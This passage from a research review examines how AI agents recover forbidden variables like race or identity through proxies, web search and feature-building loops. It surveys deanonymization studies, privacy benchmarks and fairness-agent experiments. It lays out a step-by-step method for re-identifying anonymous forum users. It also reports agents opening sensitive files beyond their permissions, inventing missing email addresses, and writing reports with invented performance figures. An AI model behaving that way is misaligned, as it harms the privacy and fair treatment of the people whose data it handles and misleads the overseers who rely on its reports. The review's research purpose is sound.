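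The theorems also prove only that an agent's policy encodes a model, and Richens and colleagues state that they do not show what the agent uses the model for. An auditor also cannot always infer the model from the agent's behaviour. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is competent at only some goals, its behaviour can be consistent with environments that differ in particular details.

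### The nearest unblocked strategy

If a forbidden variable is valuable to an agent, banning one way of getting it may lead the agent to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, described the general problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose a system searches for the best way to achieve its goal and finds X, and its designers then add a penalty for X. The system may next choose whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty, because whatever made X attractive probably makes similar options attractive too.

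Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. The programmers penalise giving people heroin, so it plans to give them cocaine. They then ban all drugs, so it plans to pay humans to administer them. Each ban works until the AI becomes capable enough to think of an option the programmers missed.

He gives three conditions for this. The system must be choosing actions for their consequences, or running another search that would find a similar option for similar reasons. The domain must be too complicated for designers to list every neighbouring option, unlike noughts and crosses. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. He concludes that designers should list permitted actions instead of forbidden ones.

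A lending agent with tools meets all three conditions. If the bank forbids it to look up race, it can use postcode instead. If the bank also bans postcode, it can use the applicant's school, and then combinations of variables that nobody at the bank would recognise as a proxy for race.

In the comments on the page, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of this but questioned its relevance. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises an explicit goal with makeshift penalties attached, because such a design would fail for many other reasons. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced systems would maximise anything over a rich set of options. He expected that they would, even if their designers intended otherwise.

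Christiano's objection is weaker for exclusion rules than for AI systems in general. A bank that tells an agent to predict defaults as accurately as possible without considering race is using the design he thought nobody would choose, as did the designers of many of the scoring systems described above. The argument he objected to has a more serious problem, which is that it does not show how good the nearest unblocked option is. In the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, reconstructing race could account for at most 8% of the gain in accuracy, so a ban on race left little accuracy to recover. The best remaining option may also be harmless. A lending agent that cannot use the flags gains far more from measuring income stability, which the bank would want it to do.

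### Search without intent

"Reason to recover" suggests that an agent deliberately tries to discover a forbidden variable, such as an applicant's race, and some recovery may happen this way. For example, an agent might write in its notes that group membership would improve its predictions, and then search for the applicant's photograph. This agent has represented the forbidden variable as worth knowing and chosen its actions accordingly.

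Selection can produce proxy use even if neither the agent nor anyone at the bank has thought about race. For example, an agent might generate 200 candidate features, test each one on a validation set (past loans held back for testing) and keep those that raise the score, including postcode. Training can select the agent's habits in the same way. If looking up applicants' addresses tended to earn higher rewards during training, the agent may do it by default, even for applicants where it doesn't help.

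An instruction not to seek out race addresses only deliberate search. An agent can follow it sincerely and still select a proxy for race, such as postcode, by keeping whatever raises the score. The problem would not be visible in the agent's notes, because the agent would record only that postcode improved the score.

The two processes can find different proxies. A procedure that adds one feature at a time and keeps it only if profit rises would reject both neighbourhood flags, because neither raises profit alone. It would never test the pair, which is worth 0.16. An agent that plans ahead could find the pair, but a procedure that scores prediction error instead of profit would keep both flags without planning.

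### When the incentive disappears

An agent has no reason to recover a forbidden variable that would not change its decisions. The clearest case is conditional independence. Once the lender knows exactly whose income is stable, group membership adds nothing to its predictions, and the value of knowing it falls from 0.5 to zero.

Even an imperfect measure of a permitted variable can remove an agent's reason to recover a forbidden one. Suppose the bank's measure of income stability is right for 90% of people in each group. Group membership still improves the predictions, but the most profitable policy is to approve everyone who appears to have a stable income and decline everyone else, whichever group they belong to, so knowing the group adds no profit. If the measure is right for only 80%, applicants from the second group who appear stable have a default risk of 11.8%, which is just too high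 for a profitable loan. Knowing the group is then worth 0.14 per applicant. A designer who cannot stop an agent from searching for the forbidden variable can therefore weaken its incentive to do so by giving it better permitted information.

The incentive also disappears if searching costs more than the information is worth. This protects a variable better when the agent must investigate each person separately. One downloaded table might give both flags for every address, and those flags would be worth 1,600 in total for 10,000 applicants. Search costs also deter an agent only if they lower its own score, which they don't if the bank pays for the searches and rewards the agent for loan profits alone.

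Finally, the goal itself can include compliance. The simplest way is to penalise violations, but the penalty has to allow for the chance of detection. If looking up race is worth 0.5 per applicant and the bank detects one lookup in ten, it must deduct more than 5 for each lookup it detects. A penalty on lookups would also leave the value of the two flags at 0.16. A more thorough approach is to give the agent no credit for any gain that depends on race, for instance with an objective that counts only effects along permitted causal paths. The agent would then gain nothing by learning race.

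An objective of this kind enforces the rule if the rule means that the variable must be "not used". If the rule means "not recovered", the objective must also penalise the agent for searching for the variable. By contrast, a goal of equal approval rates across two groups gives the agent a reason to recover group membership, because knowing who belongs to each group helps it equalise the rates.

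## What do agents recover when they can search and browse?

The models that recovered forbidden variables from ordinary data had no tools. An agent with a search engine can also look up a variable or find facts from which to infer it. Most experiments on this test whether agents can identify people, because researchers can check whether a name is correct. A lender or an employer could also use a name to find other variables, since it often leads to a photograph, an age and a list of memberships.

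In some of these experiments the user asked the agent to identify someone, in others nobody mentioned identification, and in a few the instructions prohibited it. The first kind shows what agents can do, but only the last kind tests an exclusion rule.

### From weak cues to a name

Suppose a user of an anonymous forum has mentioned, in separate posts, working as a vet, living in a certain market town and rowing for a university club. A searching agent might identify the user in four steps:

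1. It extracts cues by reading the posts and listing the facts they state or imply.
2. It proposes candidates by searching for veterinary practices in the town, whose staff pages give a dozen names.
3. It retrieves evidence by searching for each name together with "rowing", and finds one of them in an old race result.
4. It confirms the match with a detail it has not used yet, such as a post about changing jobs in 2021. If the detail doesn't fit, it goes back to the second step.

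No single cue identifies the vet. The list of candidates and the link between a name and a hobby come from the web and were not in the posts.

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, built a chain of agents that identifies people from phone location data. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to the attempt, and simulated three weeks of location points around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. The agents infer the home from where the phone is at night and the workplace from where it is on weekdays, then convert both to addresses. They check the building type in the federal register of buildings, because a detached house points to one household and a block of flats usually doesn't. They then search directories, public registers and other websites for someone who fits the addresses, and look for independent confirmation before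 giving a name.

The agents named 19 people and were right about 18. Thees and colleagues judged from their own searches that public sources were enough to identify 25 of the 43 people, so the agents found 72% of those. The average attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24. In 2007, a similar attempt with drivers' GPS traces and a phone directory named about 5% of 172 people. The simulated traces may have been easier to use than the noisier data that brokers sell.

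Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used less orderly data: search histories that AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. They discarded histories in which people appeared to have searched for their own names, then chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. For 10 of the 40, a Gemini agent with web access proposed a specific person whom the researchers could match to public records. In one case it combined a specialised profession, local institutions and the kinds of venue the person looked up to narrow the records to one person. Because the researchers picked promising histories and had no list of true identities, 10 out of 40 is not a success rate.

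### When the user asks for a name

Ko and colleagues also repeated a 2008 attack in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix film ratings. Ko's team took the rating histories of 1,000 users, labelled only by number. They copied between two and eight ratings from one history, changed about half of them by one star, shifted the dates by up to 21 days and asked an agent which user they came from. The agent could write and run code but could not search the web. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

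| Ratings known | Classical method, 14-day tolerance | Classical method, 21-day tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With two known ratings, GPT-5 identified 79.2% of users, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. A version of the classical method that tolerates date differences as large as the ones the researchers introduced identified 60.2%, which is probably the fairer comparison. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the classical method with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples. With four or more ratings, every method did well. The agents' main advantage is therefore convenience, since they needed only a plain-English description of the task, while the classical method, published in 2008, needed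 an algorithm designed for film ratings.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the open web, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an agent then searched for the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. It therefore identified 67% of all users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

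They also built a procedure that matches accounts within a fixed pool of candidates, without browsing. A language model summarises each account, a numerical comparison of the summaries produces a shortlist, and stronger models choose the best match. A confidence score then determines whether the procedure gives an answer. Requiring a higher score raises precision and lowers recall.

| Setting | Recall | Precision |
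|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, open web | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller groups of Reddit users, open web | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| Interviewed scientists, open web | 27% (9 of 33) | 82% |
| LinkedIn profiles matched to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users matched between film communities | 2.8% | 99% |
| Reddit users matched to their own posts at least a year later | About a third | 99% |

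Having stronger models choose among the shortlisted accounts produces many more correct matches when few errors are acceptable. At 99% precision, the numerical comparison alone matched 4.4% of the LinkedIn profiles, and adding this step raised the figure to 45.1%. An adapted version of the 2008 Netflix method matched 0.1%. People who had written more were also easier to match. Among the film fans, at 90% precision, recall rose from 3% for people who had discussed one film in both places to 48% for people who had discussed at least ten.

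People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so they are probably easier to identify than most. The choice of people also matters in the interviews, which come from a set of 1,250 redacted interviews about work with AI that Anthropic published. Lermen and colleagues chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and identified 9 (27%). Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried all 1,250 people, most of whom were not scientists, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when they repeated the search. Neither team had the true names to check against.

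*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, whose results on Reddit users appear above, uses one agent to plan, one to collect posts, one to extract personal details and one to resolve contradictions. When the researchers ran the system on masked tweets by public figures, GPT-4 named the author from the resulting profiles 92% of the time, compared with 72% when the extracting agent worked alone. GPT-4 could draw on whatever it remembered about famous people, so this figure would not apply to a private citizen. The agents could not search the web, but in a small trial the researchers entered the details of the ten most identifiable Reddit users into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user, and exactly one for a user whose location, occupation, education and gender the agents had inferred.

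### Searching and remembering

An agent that names someone after a search may have already known the answer. To separate recall from search, Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum. They removed the forum from the search results because it would have revealed these people's identities. The best five of the 15 model configurations they tested identified between 47% and 48% of the people.

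Without search, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still identified between 15% and 28% of the people. Wen and Li also checked whether a correct name first appeared in the agent's own query or in a search result. Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any result contained it in 22% of the interviews, and apparently learned the name from the results in another 19%. When it repeated the task without search, it again identified 81% of the people in the first group, but only 25% of those in the second. Kimi K3 would therefore still make about half of its identifications with search switched off. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra relied much more on search results.

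The hard part for those agents is finding the right page. When a person's name appeared in a search result, the agents identified the person in 91% of cases, but even the most successful configuration retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews.

Removing cues from the text only partly prevented identification. Wen and Li tested 143 interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, with an average accuracy of 75%. Masking named people, places and organisations reduced the average to 62%, and at least one model still identified 85% of the people. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%. Some models noticed the resulting contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate.

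### Recovery that nobody requested

A bank will not ask its lending agent to find out who or what an applicant is, so it matters whether agents do so unprompted. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink to test this. Each case has two tables of ten people, one identified and one anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five features but no name or ID number. Three of the features are common, and two are rare enough to single the person out.

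The researchers used the same tables with three different requests, so that any difference in results would come from the request. The first asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables. The third asked it to find a particular person in the anonymous table.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
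|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

These are averages over three kinds of shared feature, with 20 cases of each. During an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of the 20 cases where the features were personal habits and in 14 of the 20 where they were times and places.

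Ko and colleagues accepted a case only if a real analyst could plausibly have access to both tables and the analysis needed both. An agent that had to relate spending in one table to reviews in the other therefore had good reason to match rows, and nobody had told it not to. The experiment shows that ordinary work can lead to identification, but not that agents look for identities when these are of no use to the task. The large gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 also suggests that the task alone does not determine whether an agent identifies someone.

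In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured acquisition directly by checking what the agents' tool calls returned. They wrote 1,182 cases with invented records in 16 areas such as healthcare and finance. Before running any agent, they decided what information each task required and verified that an agent could complete it with that information alone. In one case, the user asks for two of a patient's laboratory results. The agent can request only those two results or the whole record, which includes a national ID number and a home address.

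All ten agents acquired sensitive information that the task did not require, at rates from 6.8% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally acquired more, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Counting only completed tasks hardly changes the rates (7.6% and 53.9% for the same two models), so unfinished tasks alone do not explain the weaker agents' low rates. However, ten agents from four model families are a small sample, and there are exceptions to the pattern. GPT-5.1 completed 86% of its tasks, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4, but acquired unnecessary information in only 20.6% of cases.

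One group of 143 cases comes closest to the problem of proxies. In one, a user asks a retailer's agent for a customer's loyalty points and delivery status. The agent can also open the customer's list of purchases, which includes prenatal vitamins and maternity clothes. After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the tools and asked the agent a pointed question about the sensitive fact, in this example whether the customer was pregnant. On average, the ten agents disclosed the fact in 53% of these cases, the highest rate for any kind of case in the benchmark.

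The 53% does not measure how often agents acquired information, and it does not show that they had inferred the sensitive fact before anyone asked. Some of the answers may also have come from something other than the listed information. Across the whole benchmark, agents disclosed the sensitive fact in an average of 13% of cases without having acquired any of that information.

Agents can also open more sensitive sources when the information they are permitted to use is incomplete. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents a form to complete and a summary of the user's details, which was either complete or missing one required item, such as an order number. The agents could also open more sensitive sources, including account pages and medical files. When returning a purchase, GPT-5.4 Mini opened 22% of these sources with a complete summary and 46% with an incomplete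 one. In a medical intake task, the share for GPT-5.4 rose from 17% to 58%.

Agents sometimes invented missing information instead of searching for it. When a job application required an email address that the summary lacked, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Gemini models made one up in every run. In a travel booking task, several models opened more sensitive sources when the summary was complete. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to the website, which they had written to encourage users to volunteer extra information. All these comparisons used that website. The researchers report an average score of about 37% for unauthorised disclosure across the agents they tested. The score combines how many kinds of information an agent submitted with how sensitive they were, so it is not the share of runs with a leak.

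The instructions in this condition did not forbid the agents from opening the other sources, although the researchers classed those sources as unauthorised.

### Instructions not to look

Four of these studies also tested an explicit instruction. Ko and colleagues told agents not to use shared features to link records across the two tables. During ordinary analysis, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's identifications from 77% to 7% and GPT-5's from 13% to zero. Task scores also fell, from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude 4.5 and from 0.87 to 0.77 for GPT-5.

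When the user asked Claude 4.5 to identify a particular person, its task score fell much further, from 0.99 to 0.45. Ko and colleagues describe this as excessive refusal. This drop is harder to interpret than the one for ordinary analysis, because the user had requested exactly what the instruction prohibited. GPT-5 lost only 0.05 under the same conditions and still identified almost nobody, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as on the instruction.

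Ko and colleagues counted an identification if it appeared anywhere in the dialogue, which could miss a match that an agent made but did not mention. Wen and Li examined the search results as well as the answers. They added an instruction not to "identify, infer, or reconstruct" anyone's identity, but still asked agents to name the person and let them search. With the instruction, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%.

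The instruction changed the agents' searches less than their answers. The person's name appeared in the search results in 77% of runs without the instruction and 44% of runs with it. In 37% of the runs where the agent declined to give a name, it had retrieved the right one. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting ever named the right person, but Gemini had retrieved the name for 62% of the interviews and GPT-5.6 Terra for 18%. Gemini also described the identifying evidence in nearly every refusal.

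Two features of the experiment probably inflate these retrieval rates. The task contradicted the instruction, which would not happen to a lending agent whose task never mentions race. The standard set-up also forced most of the models to run at least one search. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash did not have to search, and they still retrieved the name for 26% to 33% of the interviews. Some older or weaker models did not follow the instruction at all. Llama 4 Maverick named the right person slightly more often with the instruction than without it.

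Zhang and colleagues tried a system prompt that prohibited agents from exposing sensitive data without authorisation and listed the protected categories. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 acquired data unnecessarily in 11.8% of cases, down from 20.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.5%, down from 48.2%. The rate stayed above half its original level for all five agents they tested. But the prompt barely covered reading data, so an agent that opened a file without revealing its contents was arguably obeying.

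Warnings attached to the data were no more reliable. In 44 cases, the sensitive text carried a label such as "confidential" and a ban on sharing it. When questioned afterwards, five of the ten agents disclosed labelled information noticeably more often than unlabelled information, and three disclosed it less often. But the labelled and unlabelled information came from different cases, and a single case moves an agent's rate by more than two percentage points. The comparison therefore cannot show that labels attract attention, though it gives no reason to rely on them.

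Cheong and colleagues gave the most explicit instructions. They told agents which sources they could open and which fields they could submit, and to leave a field blank if the permitted sources did not contain the answer. Averaged over the four tasks, the share of runs that completed the task without unauthorised disclosure rose from 10% to 23%, but agents completed only 30% of tasks. About one completed task in five therefore still involved a disclosure. (The paper gives a figure of 77%, which appears to count failed runs as well.)

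The medical intake task most clearly separates acquiring information from disclosing it. Under the explicit restrictions, agents disclosed nothing they shouldn't have in their submissions, but they continued to open sensitive files that the instructions had placed off limits.

### Forbidden answers on the web

When the forbidden variable is the answer to a test, an agent may find it simply because the page containing it is the most relevant search result. Researchers who test forecasting agents on past events try to hide the outcomes by restricting searches to pages published before a cutoff date. Search engines do not enforce this limit reliably, because a page published before the cutoff may contain a later update or a sidebar of recent headlines.

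*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, the filtered search returned at least one page with substantial information from after the cutoff, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. A language model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (lower is better), was 0.108 with the leaky pages and 0.242 with pages free of leaks. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so most of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

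*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect on question-answering benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions in three widely used tests, agents came across the published test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. That drop would change an overall score by less than a percentage point, which could still matter when leading models are nearly tied.

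Published test material can also inflate the apparent success rate. In Wen and Li's first pass through the 1,250 Anthropic interviews, agents gave a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of these the agent had found the published collection of interviews rather than a person. Counting all 124 as identifications would have roughly doubled the apparent success rate.

### Recovery and use in the same experiment

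The studies of identity and personal data differ in what they told the agent and in what they measured afterwards:

| Study and condition | Instruction about recovery | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, Netflix and AOL | Requested | Identifications |
| Lermen and colleagues | Requested | Identifications |
| Thees and colleagues | Requested | Identifications |
| *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* | Requested | Inferred attributes and identifications |
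| Wen and Li, main test | Requested | Names retrieved and names given |
| Ko and colleagues, ordinary analysis | Not requested | Identifications and task score |
| Zhang and colleagues, main test | Not requested | Data acquired and data disclosed |
| Cheong and colleagues, missing item | Not requested | Sources opened and data submitted |
| Ko and colleagues, privacy instruction | Forbidden | Identifications and task score |
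| Wen and Li, privacy instruction | Forbidden, though the task asked for a name | Names retrieved and names given |
| Zhang and colleagues, privacy instruction | Exposure forbidden | Data acquired |
| Cheong and colleagues, explicit restrictions | Certain sources and fields forbidden | Sources opened and data submitted |

No published experiment appears to forbid a variable, give an agent tools that could recover it, and measure both whether the agent recovers it and whether it then influences a decision. The studies by Wen and Li and by Cheong and colleagues come closest, because they recorded what agents found and whether they repeated it in an answer or a form. But an agent that looked up an applicant's race, kept it out of its report and scored her lower because of it would pass that test.

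The résumé experiments by Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, measured how race influenced decisions but gave the models no tools. Nobody seems to have given a lending or hiring agent a search engine, told it not to consider race, and compared its decisions in runs where it came across the applicant's race with those in runs where it did not.

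## What happens when agents build their own features and models?

A bank could ask an agent to build a scoring model from past loans instead of having it assess applicants one by one. Machine-learning engineering agents build such models by writing code, running it and revising it. The finished model has a fixed list of inputs that an examiner can read, but the agent chose those inputs and may have created some of them.

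### A loop that keeps what works

Most of these agents repeat the same few steps:

1. Read the data and a description of the task.
2. Propose a change, such as a new feature.
3. Write a pipeline, which is the code that prepares the data and trains the model.
4. Score the result on held-out data, meaning records the model did not see in training.
5. Keep the change if the score improves.

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, describe a simple version of this called CAAFE. It gives a language model a description of the dataset, the column names and ten sample rows. The model writes code for a new feature, with a comment explaining why the feature should help. CAAFE then compares classifiers trained with and without the feature on ten random splits, and keeps the feature if accuracy and AUC rise on average. With GPT-4 proposing the features,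 the average AUC on 14 datasets rose from 0.798 to 0.822. When the researchers hid the column names and descriptions, the average rose only to 0.800, so nearly all the gain depended on that information.

The same knowledge lets a model invent proxies. Hollmann and colleagues made a dataset that contained only people's names and asked GPT-4 for features to help predict who was a doctor and who was a nurse. In the sample GPT-4 saw, every doctor had a man's name and every nurse had a woman's name ending in "a". GPT-4 proposed a feature called "end_with_a" and included a comment that such names "might be more common in females" and that the professions might have a gender bias. Nobody had asked for a column for sex. The researchers designed the sample to provoke this, so it doesn't show how often it happens.

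Hollmann and colleagues argue that the scoring step offers some protection because it discards stereotypes that the data do not support, but it also keeps proxies that predict the outcome. In the lending example with two neighbourhood flags, a model with no information has an AUC of 0.50. The first flag raises it to 0.56 and the second to 0.58, while group membership would give 0.60. CAAFE would therefore tend to keep both flags, although nobody chose them as proxies for race.

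In *AIDE*, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) apply the loop to whole programs. Their agent, AIDE, gives each script a score, such as its accuracy on held-out data. At each step it drafts a new script, debugs a broken one or makes one change to a promising one. At the end it returns the script with the highest score. *ReX-MLE* (2025), a benchmark for medical imaging, describes later agents that search differently, for instance by exploring several strategies in parallel. Like AIDE, these agents refine their code using feedback from earlier attempts.

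An instruction not to use race can affect which scripts the language model proposes, but it does not change h, the score AIDE uses to choose among them, and this makes occasional lapses more serious. If each proposal independently has a 5% chance of including a proxy for race, the chance that at least one of 20 proposals includes one is 64%, and AIDE will return such a script if the proxy gives it the highest score.

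### When the forbidden column is in the table

Agents may not need a proxy if the data include the sensitive attribute itself. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) asked ten language models to write pipelines that predict outcomes such as creditworthiness, employee performance and reoffending. Each prompt listed the available attributes and told the model to use only useful ones. The lists included sensitive attributes, such as race, sex and age, and three irrelevant ones: ID number, favourite colour and favourite prime number.

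On average, the models included a given sensitive attribute in 87.7% of pipelines. They selected attributes rather than copying the whole list. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, included 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers checked 90 of these pipelines by hand, and all of them used the sensitive attributes as ordinary predictors, never to measure or correct bias.

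This first test had no exclusion rule, and attributes like age can help predict the outcome. Bui and colleagues then repeated the test with various instructions. The table shows how often four of the models still included a sensitive attribute.

| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | CodeGemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 89% | 79% | 99% |
| Avoid biased code | 83% | 86% | 74% | 97% |
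| Do not use sensitive attributes | 59% | 57% | 38% | 91% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes, and think step by step | 41% | 46% | 40% | 97% |
| Do not use race, sex, age or other attributes named in a list | 9% | 4% | 3% | 76% |

Across the nine models in this part of the study, the general request left the average at about 90%. Banning sensitive attributes lowered it to 66%, or 58% with step-by-step reasoning. Naming the attributes worked much better in three of the four models that received a list. One reason may be that the researchers counted city and region as sensitive in some datasets, which a model might not do unless told. But that cannot explain every failure. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was told to avoid sensitive attributes and think step by step, and it dropped favourite colour and favourite prime number as irrelevant but kept race.

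The study checks only whether a pipeline directly includes a variable such as race. A pipeline that dropped race and relied on postcode instead would count as free of bias, so the low rates in the last row do not show that the models avoided proxies. The models also wrote each pipeline in one attempt, without a held-out score to reward them for finding a substitute. All nine models tested with instructions were open-weight and had at most 72 billion parameters, so a leading model might follow the instructions better.

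### Fairness requests and the score

Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested the full loop. They gave AIDE and a newer agent from Amazon, MLZero, more than 17,000 images of skin conditions and asked for a model to classify them as malignant or benign. The data included a column for skin tone. Each agent ran 28 times, seven times with each of four requests:

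- The first did not mention fairness.
- The second added "Be fair towards skin tone".
- The third also defined the goal, which was to minimise the difference in AUC between light and dark skin without reducing overall performance.
- The fourth also suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training.

| Request | What AIDE's pipelines did | What MLZero's pipelines did |
|---|---|---|
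| No mention of fairness | Ignored the skin-tone column | About half used skin tone as a predictor |
| "Be fair" | Ignored the skin-tone column | Used skin tone as a predictor |
| Goal defined | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | Similar to the row above, but 2 of 7 reported results by group |
| Methods suggested | All 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 gave groups different weights |

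The request to be fair led one agent to ignore the skin tone column and the other to use it for prediction. Neither response addresses the difference in accuracy between groups. Ignoring the column also doesn't withhold the information, because the model's inputs are photographs of skin.

More specific requests changed the code without making the results fairer. The agents' pipelines were less accurate and less fair than pipelines written by experts, and their results varied much more. The agents' AUCs were all at least 10 points below that of a panel of dermatologists. Giving groups different weights did not help, apparently because the models did little better than guessing on the darkest skin. The study covers one task. Its agents ran on GPT-4.1 and other older models, so current agents may build better classifiers.

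Richter and colleagues also found that an agent's report can be worthless as evidence. Because of a bug in AIDE, some early runs finished without successfully running any pipeline, but the agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures.

The alternative is to include fairness in what the loop optimises. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that trains a model, measures the gap between groups and adjusts the model until the gap is close to a target. Given a target difference of 5 percentage points in the rate of positive predictions, the system produced gaps of 4.3 to 6.0 points on two standard datasets. It must know who belongs to each group, so it cannot be used where a rule forbids supplying that attribute.

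Optimising for a fairness score can also produce bad models. *Can Fairness Be Automated?*, a set of guidelines for automated machine learning, warns that treating fairness solely as an optimisation problem can have adverse side effects. Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Trees*, give an extreme example. They ran an automated search for a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with the sole objective of minimising the gap between men and women. Within a few hundred attempts, the search settled on a model that predicted a low income for everyone, which reduced the gap to zero but made the model useless.

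### An agent that removed proxies

The main fairness experiment in *Talking Trees* is more encouraging. Yakushev and colleagues gave GPT-5 tools for building a decision tree, a model that reaches each prediction through a series of simple questions. They asked GPT-5 to build a tree that predicted the same incomes and was as gender-neutral as possible, even if it performed somewhat worse.

In the published excerpts of its reasoning, GPT-5 noticed that the tree relied heavily on marital status, which it linked to gender through roles such as husband and wife. It decided to exclude the marital status and relationship variables, and to adjust the tree "to avoid rediscovering proxy splits". It then considered dropping occupation and weekly working hours. GPT-4 had used similar knowledge to create a proxy in the doctor-or-nurse example, but GPT-5 used it to remove proxies because it was instructed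 to put neutrality above the score.

On a second dataset, about school performance, the columns were unlabelled, so GPT-5 first had to work out which ones recorded gender. It reasoned that gender had three categories, so it looked for sets of three yes-or-no columns in which exactly one was "yes" for every student. It planned to drop every set it found, even though this would also remove family income. An agent could use the same method to find gender columns and use them.

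The interventions only partly worked. In the income data, the request significantly reduced the gap between men and women but did not eliminate it. Results for school performance were mixed. The table shows how far the worst-off group was from the average, where 0 means no disparity.

| Disparity in school-performance predictions | Ordinary prompt | Gender-neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, by gender | 0.099 | 0.069 |
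| Positive predictions among students who truly qualified, by gender | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| Accuracy, by gender | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Positive predictions, by gender or parental education | 0.099 | 0.204 |

The last row includes parental education, a second protected attribute that the researchers deliberately left out of the prompt. Including it doubled the worst disparity. They conclude that users must name every attribute they want to protect, which fits Bui and colleagues' finding that a list worked better than a general ban. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise.

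These results also cannot show how much removing the proxies helped. In the income task, GPT-5 also planned to give women's records more weight in training and to raise the predictions for branches of the tree that contained mostly women. Both steps rely on knowing people's sex, so the experiment comes closer to testing equal outcomes than to testing whether sex was "not used". The proxy test that Ceccon and colleagues used would be a more direct check, because it would show whether the remaining columns still reveal sex.

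### Adding outside data

An agent with web access can also add columns from other sources, for example by matching applicants' postcodes to census tables. In *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) use causal reasoning to choose which of these columns to add, and prove that the columns their algorithm chooses cannot make the data less fair by a causal definition.

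In the lending example, suppose the bank accepts income stability as a fair basis for decisions. A new column is then safe to add if it is conditionally independent of group given income stability, because it adds no information about group beyond what income stability already provides. A record of late rent payments would pass this test if lateness depended only on income stability. The neighbourhood flag would fail, because it still helps to predict group among people with equally stable incomes. The bank must also test the new columns together, since some reveal group only in combination.

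A stricter approach is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. This guarantees counterfactual fairness, but the survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) points out that protected attributes often affect most of the features in a dataset.

Agents could also construct fairer features from the ones they have. Simply dropping columns to remove the influence of sensitive attributes can reduce accuracy. *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness* (Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan, 2021) presents a system that instead builds new features and selects combinations that do well on both accuracy and fairness. Unlike an earlier method, it doesn't add or delete records. On three well-known datasets, it achieved higher accuracy than other fairness methods, with similar or better fairness.

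Constructing features can help because combining them can hide a protected attribute as well as reveal it. Suppose that women in a dataset earn £5,000 less than men in both their previous and current jobs, but that pay rises are the same for both sexes. Each salary then carries information about sex, but the difference between them does not. If the pay rise is what predicts repayment, a model can use it without either salary.

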